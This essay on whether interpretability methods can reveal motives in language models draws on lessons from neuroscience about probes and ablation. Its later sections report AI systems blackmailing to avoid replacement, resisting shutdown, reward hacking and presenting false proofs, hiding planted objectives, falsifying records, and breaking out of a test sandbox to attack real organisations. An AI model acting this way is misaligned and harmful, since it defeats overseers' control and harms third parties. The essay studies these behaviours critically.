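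This access removes several obstacles to the human research. Doctors rarely have test results from before a patient's brain injury, but a researcher can test a network before and after ablating part of it. Nobody could make Meffert's offenders forget the instruction to empathise, but a language model carries nothing over from one run to the next unless someone puts it in the prompt. Hein's team had 34 participants, while a network can answer any number of prompts, although the answers all come from a single network.

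Researchers can replace the internal activity that one prompt produces in an artificial neural network with the activity from another prompt, and see whether the answer changes to match the second prompt. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) notes that this is often technically infeasible in brains. Had it been feasible, an experimenter could have transferred part of an empathic observer's brain state to an observer who felt little empathy, and seen whether the second observer then offered to take Elaine's place.

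### What a network does not share with a brain

Human brains share a layout, so a surgeon can find the vmPFC in a new patient. Artificial neural networks have no such common layout. If researchers train two networks of the same design on the same text, but start from different random numbers, the two will generally use different units for similar work. Researchers therefore can't assume that unit 512 does the same thing in both networks.

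Different networks may share some organisation at a coarser level. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2026) grouped the internal features of a small language model into 270 "parcels" according to the tasks that activated them. When these were compared with parcels in two other models, matched parcels behaved much more alike than a random baseline would predict. This is a reason not to assume that every network needs its own map. But the correspondence was partial, and two of the three models belong to the same family, Google's Gemma.

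Artificial neural networks also did not evolve from any ancestor of ours. When researchers silenced the cingulate cortex of rats, they could hope to learn something about people because rats and people inherited similar brains from a common ancestor. Sharkey and colleagues give examples of networks that solve familiar problems in unfamiliar ways. Image models may recognise an elephant more by the texture of its hide than by its shape, or a fish by the fingers of the angler holding it. A small network that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 9 + 5 makes 2) used a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as combinations of waves, instead of carrying digits as a person might. Researchers understood this method only afterwards. So when a person and a language model give the same kindly answer, we have much less reason to think that similar states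 produced both answers than we would with two people.

There is also no established catalogue of a network's mental states. Poldrack complained that psychologists' categories were too coarse, but psychologists can at least begin with states that people recognise in themselves, such as pain and fear. Researchers who study networks mostly borrow the human categories. He and colleagues use the example of deception to ask what "lying" would mean for an AI system, and under what conditions it could lie at all. They observe that most research has looked for the circuits involved, although defining lying is arguably more basic. A researcher who looks for a lying circuit without a definition may find a circuit for fiction, error or role-play.

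That danger is especially great for language models because they learn from human writing, much of which is about motives. A network predicting the next line of a novel about a poisoner will do better if it represents that he wants his aunt's money. Researchers might then find a pattern of activity that reliably marks greed, even though greed isn't driving what the network does. The same doubt applies to the directions for emotions that researchers have found in language models.

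People also represent motives they don't have, as a detective does when she works out why a suspect committed a crime. A decoder trained on human scans could therefore mistake a motive that someone is only thinking about for one that she has. But we already know that the detective has motives of her own, such as wanting to solve the case. With networks, researchers are also trying to find out whether they have any motives of their own.

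### The dead salmon and the untrained network

Despite these differences, researchers who study networks have repeated some of the errors of brain research. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two fields and proposes five principles for getting from a finding to an explanation. (These are not the Hu and Jiang who explained vmPFC damage by emotion regulation.) Under these principles, researchers would check whether they are looking at the right kind of unit, whether the network uses the information they have found in it, what a component does as well as whether it matters, how components depend on one another, and what remains the same in other conditions and models. As a preliminary, Hu and colleagues warn that every result depends partly on how researchers measure it.

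A famous neuroscience experiment illustrates that warning. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond. A typical scan contains about 130,000 voxels, so if researchers test each one separately and accept a one-in-a-thousand risk of error, noise alone should make about 130 look active. The salmon's active spots disappeared when Bennett's team corrected for such false positives, according to Science News' *Trawling the brain*. Networks offer even more places to look, and at the same threshold, a search through a million features would turn up about a thousand by chance.

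*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar problem that is harder to fix. Many popular methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random connection strengths, which have learned nothing. One experiment used BERT, a language model, and 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Probes used the trained network's activations to predict whether a review was favourable, and did much better than guessing. The experimenters then randomised BERT's connection strengths 100 times and trained new probes each time. They could not statistically distinguish the trained network from the random ones at any layer (the successive stages of processing).

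The random networks did well because the probe itself is trained. Even a random network turns "awful" and "superb" into different patterns of numbers, and with enough labelled examples a probe can learn which patterns go with which verdict. Its success shows only that the words in the review carry information about the verdict. Similarly, a probe that had learned to detect mentions of poison could be mistaken for a detector of murderous motives.

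Correcting for the number of tests would not remove this error, because the probe's success on a random network is real and repeatable. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends using the random networks as the standard of comparison:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) ÷ (1 + number of random networks tried)

If a trained network outperforms all 100 random ones, p is about 0.01. Some findings pass this test. Probes for parts of speech did better on BERT's middle layers than on the random networks. Probes for the map coordinates of named places did better on the last layers of a different model than on versions of that model with random processing layers. With the film reviews, the trained network's advantage grew in BERT's later layers, so it may have learned something about sentiment even though the test could not confirm it.

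Researchers can compare a trained artificial network with a random one, whereas neuroscientists cannot obtain a living human brain that has normal anatomy and has learned nothing. But outperforming a random network is weak evidence about motives, because any network that had learned to represent the greed of fictional characters would do so. To test for greed in the network itself, researchers would need to compare its activity when greed could explain its own choices with its activity when greed only appears in the text.

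### Information that plays no part in the answer

Researchers have to decide where to look for a pattern before they can ask what it means. Early studies of networks examined single units, much as neuroscientists once examined single neurons, but Sharkey and colleagues report that one unit often responds to several unrelated things. Attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another, often do too. Neuroscientists face the same difficulty. Hu and colleagues cite a study of the prefrontal cortex in which researchers could still read details of a task from the joint activity of many neurons after excluding the neurons that responded selectively. Hein's team likewise claimed to find a difference between motives in the connections among regions after finding none in the regions' activity.

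Failing to find a deception unit would be weak evidence that a network never deceives, because the relevant activity might be spread over thousands of units. But single units can still be informative. Researchers have found some in image networks that respond to recognisable things and change the output when manipulated. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend treating the choice of unit of analysis as a hypothesis and testing it against larger and smaller units.

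Even if researchers read the right units, the network may not use the information they find there. Researchers can tell what category of thing a person is looking at, such as a face or a house, from activity across much of her visual system. But a 2018 study by Grootswagers and colleagues, which Hu and colleagues discuss, found that only some of that activity predicted how people categorised what they saw. The experimenters could also read the category from the rest, but had no evidence that it influenced people's answers.

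In artificial networks, as in brains, being able to decode a property from activity does not show that the property influenced the response. Ravichander and colleagues found in 2021 that language models can encode linguistic properties that their training task does not require. In the same year, Elazar and colleagues removed selected properties from a model's activations and measured how much its behaviour changed. The accuracy with which a probe could read a property did not reliably predict how much removing it changed the model's behaviour.

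A representation of a goal is a motive only if it influences the output, so finding such a representation in a network does not establish a motive. Suppose a probe reads from a model's activations that a piece of advice would hurt the user, and the model gives that advice. The information might have led the model to give the advice, or the model might have given the same advice without it. EVR, too, could state considerations that did not govern his conduct. In a network, researchers can test whether the information mattered by erasing it and checking whether the model still gives the advice.

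### What an alarm from a probe is worth

Even if further research shows that a network uses the information a probe reads, most of the probe's alarms may be false, for the reason Poldrack gave when he calculated how strongly activity in Broca's area indicates language processing. In an invented example, a probe for harmful motives fires in 90 per cent of cases with a harmful motive and 10 per cent of cases without one. If one answer in a hundred comes from a harmful motive, about 11 in 12 alarms are false.

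Suppose that 100 of 10,000 answers have a harmful motive behind them, and that the probe fires for 90 of these and for 990 of the other 9,900. Only 90 of its 1,080 alarms are then correct, so the probability of a harmful motive after an alarm is about 8 per cent. The probability is this low because harmful motives are rare in the example. The probe is good by the standards of brain imaging, with a Bayes factor of 9 compared with about 2.3 for Broca's area.

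An 8 per cent chance of a harmful motive can justify a closer look at an answer, but it would not justify saying that the model meant harm. A reviewer who checked only the 1,080 flagged answers would catch nine-tenths of the harmful cases with about a tenth of the work of checking every answer. An alarm would make a harmful motive more likely than not only if the probe fired in fewer than about 0.9 per cent of harmless cases.

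Running the same prompt again would not help, because it would reproduce the same activations and so the same mistake. If a second probe of equal quality also fired, the probability would rise to 45 per cent, but only if the two probes made their mistakes independently, which they probably would not if they were trained on the same examples.

The false-alarm rate of 10 per cent is also an average, and false alarms may be concentrated where they do most damage. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the probe fires in 60 per cent of harmless conversations about crime fiction. An alarm in such a conversation has a Bayes factor of only 1.5, so it raises the probability of a harmful motive from 1 per cent to about 1.5 per cent. Researchers can measure the false-alarm rate for each kind of harmless conversation by running the probe on thousands of examples. The detection rate of 90 per cent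 is much harder to measure, because they need cases in which they already know that a harmful motive is present. To estimate the starting probability of 1 per cent, they need to know how often such motives are present in the model's ordinary use.

### When an intervention misleads

Intervening in a system can also mislead, because the change that follows may result from the intervention only indirectly. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) showed how badly this can mislead in a study of zebra finches. Male zebra finches learn a song in youth and repeat it for life. The researchers studied Nif, a small brain area that sends signals to HVC, an area essential to the song.

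When the team silenced Nif with a drug in five birds, the birds' songs resembled the babbling of young birds just starting to learn within about 20 minutes. In five other birds, the team destroyed Nif permanently. When these birds began to sing again two days later, their songs were much as before. They hadn't sung in between, so they had not relearned their songs. The drug experiment alone would have suggested that Nif helps to produce the song.

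To find out what had happened, the team recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on one side of the brain. HVC's activity dropped sharply at once, then recovered over hours and days, and the song recovered with it. The song had failed because HVC suddenly lost its usual input from Nif and could not work normally until it adjusted, not because Nif produced the song. An injection just above Nif, and closer to HVC, left the song intact, so the drug had not disrupted the song by leaking into HVC.

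The team found the same discrepancy in rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Temporarily silencing the motor cortex disrupted the skill, but destroying it left the skill intact. One rat had its motor cortex silenced and later destroyed, and it performed normally ten days after the destruction. Stimulating the area with light also disrupted the skill. Adding activity can therefore be as misleading as removing it, so the change produced by steering a network may not show what the added direction normally does.

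Ablation in a network resembles the drug more than the permanent lesion. The later layers suddenly receive input unlike anything they received in training, and they cannot adjust because their connection strengths are fixed. If a model stops giving manipulative answers after an ablation, researchers may have removed a motive to manipulate, or they may only have disrupted the later layers that compose any complicated answer. They could imitate Otchy's comparison by training the ablated network a little further on text unrelated to manipulation. If the manipulative answers returned, the ablated part was probably not their source.

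With networks, researchers may also be prone to the opposite error of underestimating a component's importance. Hu and colleagues compare the songbirds with a 2024 study in which Rushing and Nanda ablated attention heads in language models and found that later components partly made up for the loss. This self-repair needs no recovery time or learning, because it happens while the network processes the same prompt. Suppose a head normally adds 10 points to the score of a certain answer, and later heads add 7 extra points when it is missing. The ablation will show a loss of only 3 points, so the head will look much less important than it is. Rushing and Nanda found that the amount of repair varies from one input to another, so researchers cannot apply a standard correction.

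An ablation therefore measures both what a part contributes and how everything downstream reacts to its removal. Hu and colleagues propose that researchers first say what operation they think the part performs, then predict where the effect of an intervention should appear and which later quantities should change or stay the same. For example, someone who thinks a direction carries a wish to please the user could predict that removing it will reduce flattery but not the model's ability to recognise what would flatter. The patients with brain damage could not provide such clean comparisons because no two had the same lesion.

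Swapping in activity from another prompt disrupts a network less than blanking a component, because the network does sometimes produce the replacement activity. But the results can vary with the choice of replacement and with how researchers score the effect, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that replacing only part of a component's activity can switch on an alternative pathway that the network was not using. According to He and colleagues, a successful swap shows that the change is enough to alter the behaviour, but not that the behaviour depends on it.

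### Two routes to one answer

If either of two pathways in a system can do a job, removing one may change very little. *Methods matter* gives an example from the control of rapid eye movements in animals. Permanent damage to either the frontal eye field or the superior colliculus impairs these movements only for a while, but damage to both impairs them persistently. A researcher who damaged only one might have concluded that it was unimportant.

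In 2016, Nuo Li's team found a more complex arrangement in mice. While a mouse waits to make a planned movement, neurons on both sides of its motor cortex show preparatory activity. When the team briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the wait was over. Evidently, each side could maintain the plan alone and restore it in the other. Neither experiment would have shown this by itself, which is why Hu and colleagues treat how components relate to each other as a separate question from what each component does.

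*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that duplicate pathways are common in networks and are a deeper problem than false positives. A common way to test an explanation is to keep only the part of the network it describes, remove the rest and see whether the network still produces the answer. If either of two pathways is enough on its own, both pass this test. Two researchers could then publish different explanations with perfect scores, and preferring the simpler one would not settle the matter if the pathways were equally simple. Removing the pathways one at a time would show that neither is necessary.

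An action can have two motives, each sufficient without the other. A shopkeeper may give correct change because he thinks it right and also because he wants customers to return, and either motive might be enough. If a language model refuses to help with a burglary, it may likewise have one state that represents harm to the householder and another that represents disapproval of the answer, each sufficient for the refusal. Researchers who ablated the first state and still got a refusal might wrongly infer that concern about harm played no part. It would also be wrong to ablate the second state, still get a refusal, and conclude that concern about harm was the model's only real motive.

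Repeating a study on other networks can show which parts of an explanation are worth keeping. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that the steps networks use to carry out a task can stay much the same while the components that perform those steps change during training or differ between models of different sizes. They also report that sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity down into simpler features, may find different features each time researchers train one, although together the features occupy much the same part of the activity. An explanation based on one particular feature may therefore fail to replicate even when a more general description would replicate.

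Similar behaviour can come from different internal activity. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers permanently muted many of the inhibitory neurons in HVC, a brain region that songbirds use to sing. The birds' songs were badly disrupted for 30 to 90 days and then returned nearly to normal, although some of the brain activity remained abnormal. Similarly, a motive that researchers identified in one artificial network could be missing from another that gives all the same answers.

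### Is complete access enough?

One could still argue that brain research is a poor guide to research on artificial networks. Brain researchers had blurred measurements of a few people and could seldom intervene, whereas network researchers have exact measurements and can intervene as they like. On this view, the failures of brain research came from the limits of scanners, and there is no reason to expect them in network research, which doesn't need scanners.

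In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested standard neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, the Apple I's processor, which engineers understand completely. A simulation gave them the state of all 3,510 transistors at every moment. They used three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as examples of the chip's behaviour.

Jonas and Kording first interfered with each transistor in turn and checked whether each game still got as far as drawing its first picture. All the games failed with 1,560 of the transistors, two failed with another 200, and only one failed with another 186. The transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, and a game fails if it needs the operation that was disrupted. A researcher who studied lesions might still call a transistor that only Donkey Kong needed a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas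 and Kording also found transistors whose activity closely tracked the brightness of the latest point on the screen, although the ones they examined had no direct role in setting it.

Some results were correct. One method, which summarised the activity of all the transistors as a few underlying signals, picked out the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. But none of the methods came close to revealing that the chip fetches, decodes and carries out instructions in a repeating cycle, which electrical engineering students learn. Jonas and Kording concluded that unlimited data would not be enough to understand a brain.

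Their study shows that complete access is not enough with those methods, but it did not fully test what access makes possible. They simulated only ten seconds of each game, and even starting a game requires many kinds of computation at once. They suggest that lesions would have been far more informative if they had controlled exactly which instructions the chip was carrying out. They also warn against generalising too readily from chips to brains, which work more slowly and do far more at once.

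Researchers who study networks do have that sort of control, and it has sometimes helped them. They worked out how the small network did modular addition, even though it used a method they had not expected. This counts against the view that networks must remain as opaque as brains. But this was a favourable case, because the researchers knew exactly what problem the network was solving and could check every answer.

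The argument from access therefore holds for errors caused by poor measurement and small samples. But even perfect measurement would leave the hypothetical probe's 990 false alarms, because the activity the probe detects also occurs in harmless cases. Perfect measurement also would not show whether a network is representing greed or acting from it.

Jonas and Kording could recognise the Donkey Kong transistor as a mistake because people had designed the chip and knew what its parts were for. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a network's developers design only the training process and almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. A researcher who finds a "greed direction" in a language model can measure it precisely, but she has no blueprint to check whether the name is right.

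## What have experiments inside language models shown about motives?

*Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (Anthropic, 2026) describes patterns of activation in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotions such as fear and desperation. Adding some of these patterns to the model's activations made it more likely to blackmail someone or cheat on a task. The researchers say that the model has "functional emotions", but they do not claim that it feels anything.

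### How the researchers found the emotion vectors

The researchers listed 171 words for emotions, including "happy", "afraid", "brooding" and "proud", and had Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which characters experienced each emotion. They then ran the stories back through the model, recorded its activations and identified the pattern characteristic of each emotion, which they call an emotion vector. Researchers can measure how active each vector is at any point in a text, or use it to steer the model.

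The researchers first checked the vectors on a large collection of other documents, and each vector was most active on passages clearly linked to its emotion. A vector derived from stories about fear might still detect only frightening words, so they also used prompts that differed only in a single number. In one, a user says how much Tylenol (paracetamol) they have taken and asks for advice. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active just before the model replied, and the "calm" vector became less active. The "afraid" vector therefore responds to more than emotional vocabulary, but its activity need not be the model's own fear, since a model that only recognised an overdose as frightening could show the same pattern.

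The team also tested the model's preferences by offering it pairs of activities from a list of 64, which ranged from being trusted with something important to helping defraud elderly people. The model tended to choose activities that activated the vectors for pleasant emotions. Steering it with one of these vectors while it read an option made it favour that option.

Later results are less clear. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) discusses the system card, a developer's report on how it tested a model, for the more capable Claude Mythos Preview. The emotion vectors active on preferred tasks tended to be those for intense emotions, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.43 across models. Correlations with how pleasant the emotion was were weaker, from −0.14 to 0.22. The vectors may therefore indicate how engaged a model is with a task more than how much it likes the task.

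The model seems to learn most of these vectors in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text written largely by people. Later training changes how active they are. In Sonnet 4.5, it made "broody" and "gloomy" more active and "enthusiastic" less active. The vectors mostly represent whichever emotion is relevant to the text the model is about to produce, rather than a lasting mood. When Claude writes a story, for example, they temporarily represent the characters' emotions.

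### Blackmail and cheating

In the blackmail experiment, the model played Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. It read emails revealing that another AI system was about to replace it and that the executive in charge of replacing it was having an affair. The "desperate" vector first became active when the model read the executive's pleas to a colleague to keep the affair quiet. It became active again as the model wrote its own response, and peaked as the model reasoned that it had only seven minutes left and decided on blackmail. When the model went back to sending ordinary emails, the vector returned to its normal level.

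The researchers then used steering to test whether the vector influenced the decision. An early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22 per cent of runs across a set of similar scenarios. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, report that adding desperation and suppressing calm raised the rate to 72 per cent, and that steering in the opposite direction lowered it to zero. The version Anthropic released rarely uses blackmail.

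Other emotions had less predictable effects. Moderate steering towards anger increased blackmail, but with stronger steering the model told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. Suppressing the "nervous" vector also increased blackmail.

The team found a similar pattern in reward hacking, which means gaming a test instead of doing the task. They gave the model programming tasks that it could not complete honestly, such as adding up a list of numbers in an impossibly short time. The "desperate" vector rose after each failure, peaked when the model considered cheating, and fell once the model found a shortcut that passed the tests without solving the general problem. Adding the "desperate" vector made the model cheat more, and adding the "calm" vector made it cheat less.

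Suppressing calm made the model cheat more and write outbursts in capital letters. Adding desperation increased cheating just as much, but the model's written reasoning sometimes stayed composed and methodical. Someone who only checked the text for signs of agitation would have missed those cases.

*Gemotions* describes an attempt to repeat the blackmail experiment in a different model, Google's Gemma 4. The model blackmailed in 86 per cent of runs without steering, 89 per cent with added desperation, 82 per cent with added calm and 91 per cent with calm suppressed. These differences are in the expected direction but small. The experimenters would need about 1,900 runs per condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference between 86 and 89 per cent. Added desperation also had little room to increase the rate, because it was already high without steering.

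### Was desperation the motive?

The steering experiments show that the "desperate" vector can influence what Sonnet 4.5 does. This is better evidence that the vector affects behavior than a probe's reading would be, but it isn't enough to show a motive, which must also be directed at a goal.

Desperation does not specify a goal. A father may be desperate to get medicine for his child, and a gambler to win back his losses. If each steals, desperation helps explain the theft, but we still need to know what each wanted. The model playing Alex might have been trying to avoid replacement, trying to continue its work for the company, or continuing a story about a cornered machine the way such stories usually go. Adding desperation could increase blackmail in any of these cases.

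Steering might also change what the model believes about its situation. A steered model might treat the same emails as more threatening and resort to blackmail for that reason, even if its motives haven't changed. The same difficulty arose in Batson's experiments, where a test of a motive also tested what people believed.

It is also uncertain how much desperation contributes when nobody steers the model. Steering along several directions changed the blackmail rate, so the model's decision seems easy to disturb. The fall in that rate to zero suggests something along the "desperate" and "calm" directions matters in ordinary runs too. But a very calm model might avoid every drastic action, whatever its reason for considering one.

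Anthropic compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's feelings affect the performance. The comparison fits the evidence well, because the same vector was active for the executive's desperation and for Alex's. But this also means that a high reading on the vector does not show whose desperation the model is representing. According to Peiris, the researchers acknowledge that details of the settings in their stories may have partly confounded the vectors.

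### Emotions, concepts or situations

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross argue that the vectors represent concepts of emotions, not emotions themselves. They point out that the same event can frighten one person and excite another, and that imaging studies have not found a consistent pattern of brain activity for each emotion. A single, stable "afraid" vector therefore looks to them more like knowledge of what fear is than like fear itself.

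This argument is weaker than it seems. Anthropic's method extracts what many stories about fear share, so it would produce a single vector even if the model represented fear somewhat differently in each story. Also, blurred scans of human brains may show no consistent regional activity even if there is a consistent pattern at a finer scale.

Goldenberg and Gross's other argument is stronger. Fear in people narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and it lasts long enough to shape a whole episode of behaviour. They say that nothing comparable happens inside a language model, because the structure of its computation is fixed. This goes too far, because how strongly attention heads draw on each part of a text depends on the activations, so steering might narrow the model's attention. Researchers could measure this, but Anthropic measured mainly what the model wrote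 and chose. Until they do, the case for calling these states emotions is incomplete. The finding that the vectors do not track a lasting mood also supports Goldenberg and Gross.

The cosmologist Hiranya Peiris proposes that the model mainly represents situations. It may represent that it has few options left, that someone is watching, or that a step is irreversible. People describe such situations in emotional language, so an emotion vector would capture part of the representation. On this view, steering with the desperation vector changes the model's behavior because desperation is correlated with being trapped, and the representation of being trapped drives the behavior.

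Peiris supports this with results from the Mythos Preview system card. In one set of experiments, vectors for pleasant emotions made destructive actions more common, and vectors for unpleasant emotions made them less common. Yet desperation, which is unpleasant, tended to rise before reward hacking. A vector for paranoia, an emotional state, had the same effect on destructive actions as one for perfectionism, a personality trait. Peiris argues that both put the model into a careful frame of mind, and that this is a simpler explanation than emotion.

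In another case, the model tried to find a proof that did not exist. The desperation vector rose during the attempt, fell when the model settled on a trivial trick, and rose briefly when the model doubted that the trick would work. The hope and satisfaction vectors then rose as the model presented a false proof. Peiris finds satisfaction with a false proof hard to explain as an emotion, but people are often satisfied with proofs that turn out to be wrong.

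Peiris also argues that if desperation caused the cheating, steering towards it should have produced visibly desperate text. That does not follow, because a desperate person can plan a fraud calmly. The claim that desperation has no causal role is also hard to reconcile with the steering results, unless steering works by changing how the model represents its situation. The account based on situations is very flexible, since a critic can almost always find a description of the situation that fits what the model did.

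Peiris proposes a useful test, which is to measure emotion vectors in two cases Anthropic analysed where Mythos Preview concealed what it was doing. For these cases, the system card reports only features found by sparse autoencoders, such as one for avoiding suspicion, and not emotion vectors. If the emotion vectors were flat while the concealment features were active, monitoring emotions would miss some of the most worrying behaviour. That would be an important practical result, though it would not show that desperation was irrelevant to blackmail.

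Another proposed test checks whether features related to reward hacking become active before desperation rises. Peiris says that this order would show that desperation is a correlate, not a cause. But desperation can contribute even when something else comes first, as when a person realises she is trapped, becomes desperate and then cheats.

### Finding an objective that researchers have planted

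Nobody can check these interpretations against a known answer, because nobody knows what Sonnet 4.5 wanted, if it wanted anything. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues created a case with a known answer by training a language model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked teams of researchers to identify that objective.

The objective was to exploit errors in reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training. Marks's team first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 supposed flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these flaws and to hide that it was doing so. The model also exploited flaws left out of this later training. An objective of doing whatever reward models score highly would explain this, while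 a set of separate habits would not.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to the model's internal states and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, failed. The successful teams' methods included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to elicit the objective, and searches of the training data.

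This shows that investigators can sometimes discover a hidden objective, but not how much they can learn from internal states alone. The training data included documents describing the flaws that the model exploited. Reading them is more like finding a suspect's written instructions than like reading his motive from a brain scan. The unsuccessful team had neither the training data nor the internal states, so comparing the teams cannot show how much each kind of access helped.

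Later that year, Anthropic tested automated investigators on the same model. A single AI agent found the hidden objective in 13 per cent of attempts, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42 per cent. *AuditBench* (2026), by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, tested 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users or a secret political loyalty. Their investigating agent did best with tools that only sent prompts to the model and read its answers. Tools that examined the model's internal states sometimes helped, but less.

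The results for internal methods may improve, since an agent can use a good tool badly. But the current results are a reason to doubt that access to a network's activations automatically helps investigators find its goals.

Planted objectives may also be unusually easy to find. Marks's team taught the objective partly through documents that described it, so the model probably acquired concepts that investigators could name. Ordinary training rewards many kinds of answer without describing a goal, and may produce a tendency that has no simple name or that appears only in certain circumstances. In *AuditBench*, models that had learned a hidden behaviour from documents were easier to investigate than models that had learned it from examples, which gives some support to this worry.

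Experimenters can also mislabel an objective they plant in a model, just as they can mislabel a motive they induce in people. The objective of Marks's model might have been to get high scores from reward models, or the model might have learned to behave like the AI system that the documents described. Either would lead it to put chocolate in a recipe and could lead it to exploit new flaws in reward models. An investigator who reports that the model exploits reward models has correctly identified what Marks's team planted, but may not have identified the model's ultimate objective.

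### A motive or a role?

Narrow training can change a model's behavior far beyond the task it was trained on. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write computer code with hidden security flaws. The trained model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. One possible explanation is that the training gave the model a general motive to do harm.

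Miles Wang, Tom Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's activations before and after such training. Several features had become more active, and the one they called "toxic persona" had the strongest effect on the bad behaviour. Adding it to the original model produced malicious answers, and suppressing it in the retrained model reduced them.

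In ordinary text, this feature was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. This suggests that the narrow training made the model play a type of character it had already learned from its earlier training text. Some models that write out their reasoning before answering mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored good behaviour, which is easier to understand if the narrow training had changed the model's role than if it had given the model a new goal.

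The feature is better evidence of a role, or of a general disposition to answer badly, than of a motive. An actor who plays Iago speaks maliciously without wanting to harm anyone, because he has his own motives behind the role. A language model may have no such motives. If it consistently played a villain and took effective steps towards the villain's ends, the difference between playing the role and having the motives would matter much less. But the retrained model's insecure code, dangerous advice and praise for tyranny served no common end, although a villain might produce any of them.

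### When changed instructions overturned a motive

Researchers can sometimes rule out a supposed motive without looking inside a model. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave models a series of simple problems on a computer and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. Some models disabled the shutdown mechanism. Many readers took this as a sign that the models wanted to preserve themselves.

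In 2025, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda examined resistance to shutdown in one of these models, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports that the model's written reasoning showed a misguided attempt to finish what it took to be its main task. When the researchers stated in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority, the model stopped resisting.

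Gemini therefore did not resist shutdown at all costs. It may have treated the shutdown as an obstacle to solving the problems it had been given, in which case avoiding it was at most an instrumental goal. A general wish to survive would be harder to reconcile with how readily the model gave way. However, the experiment does not rule out such a wish, because the model might have a weak preference for continuing to run that a clear instruction outweighs.

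The result also may not apply to every model. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, which differed greatly in how often they resisted. Clearer and stronger instructions affected their behaviour, as the ambiguity account predicts. But models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers put general instructions, than when it was in the user's message. This is surprising if the models were simply trying to follow the instructions with the most authority.

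METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) infers from messages and reasoning records that a group of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked. The agents had falsified some of those messages and records.

### What Anthropic concluded from its own incidents

Anthropic has since combined several methods to investigate why its models attacked real organisations. The attacks happened during security exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional company's systems and retrieve secret information. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up left access open. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of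 them to enter a security company's database.

In July 2026, Anthropic said, based on the models' written reasoning, that they seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. It withdrew the claim in September and acknowledged that it should not have relied solely on what Claude said it believed. Nisbett and Wilson's warning about people's explanations of their own conduct also applied here.

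The investigators showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident without its context. The copies judged that 79 per cent of it came from real systems, while the original model had clearly said so in only 1 per cent of its actions. Anthropic attributes the gap to biased reasoning. Some of the gap may have been reasonable, because the original model had been told that it had no internet access and the copies had not. But that can hardly justify ignoring the growing signs that the systems were real over hundreds of actions.

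Resampling provided better evidence. The investigators returned to the point in the transcript just before Mythos 5 committed to the malicious upload, changed the information available to it, and ran it again. Signs that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which its text described the internet as real or possibly real from about 11 to 88 per cent. Yet it continued to act outside its permitted environment in about 45 per cent of runs, whatever signs it was given. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22 per cent of runs.

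Confidence that nothing was real therefore does not fully explain why Mythos 5 acted as it did. It behaved more like someone who is aware of a risk and carries on until the harm is certain. Anthropic calls this recklessness. The term describes how little the possible harm restrained the model, but it does not identify the model's goal. The evidence that the goal was to complete the exercise comes mostly from the models' behavior, since they kept working on the assigned task in every incident. Anthropic found no sign of any other goal.

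Instructions about the exercise also had a large effect. A reminder to stay within the listed systems stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of runs when the reminder was the last thing in the text, but in only 40 per cent when the model had taken three more turns since. Anthropic suggests that the model gathers momentum from its own recent actions. If so, the model may have kept going partly because of something closer to a habit than to a desire for the result.

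The internal evidence was the least decisive. One tool measured how closely the model's activations resembled those that usually come before words such as "probably" and "perhaps". The resemblance was elevated at 11.6 per cent of positions in sentences that described the environment as simulated, and at 8.2 per cent in comparable text. Another tool translates activations into ordinary language. Its output suggested that the environment was real in 44 of the 234 actions where the model's written reasoning described it as simulated.

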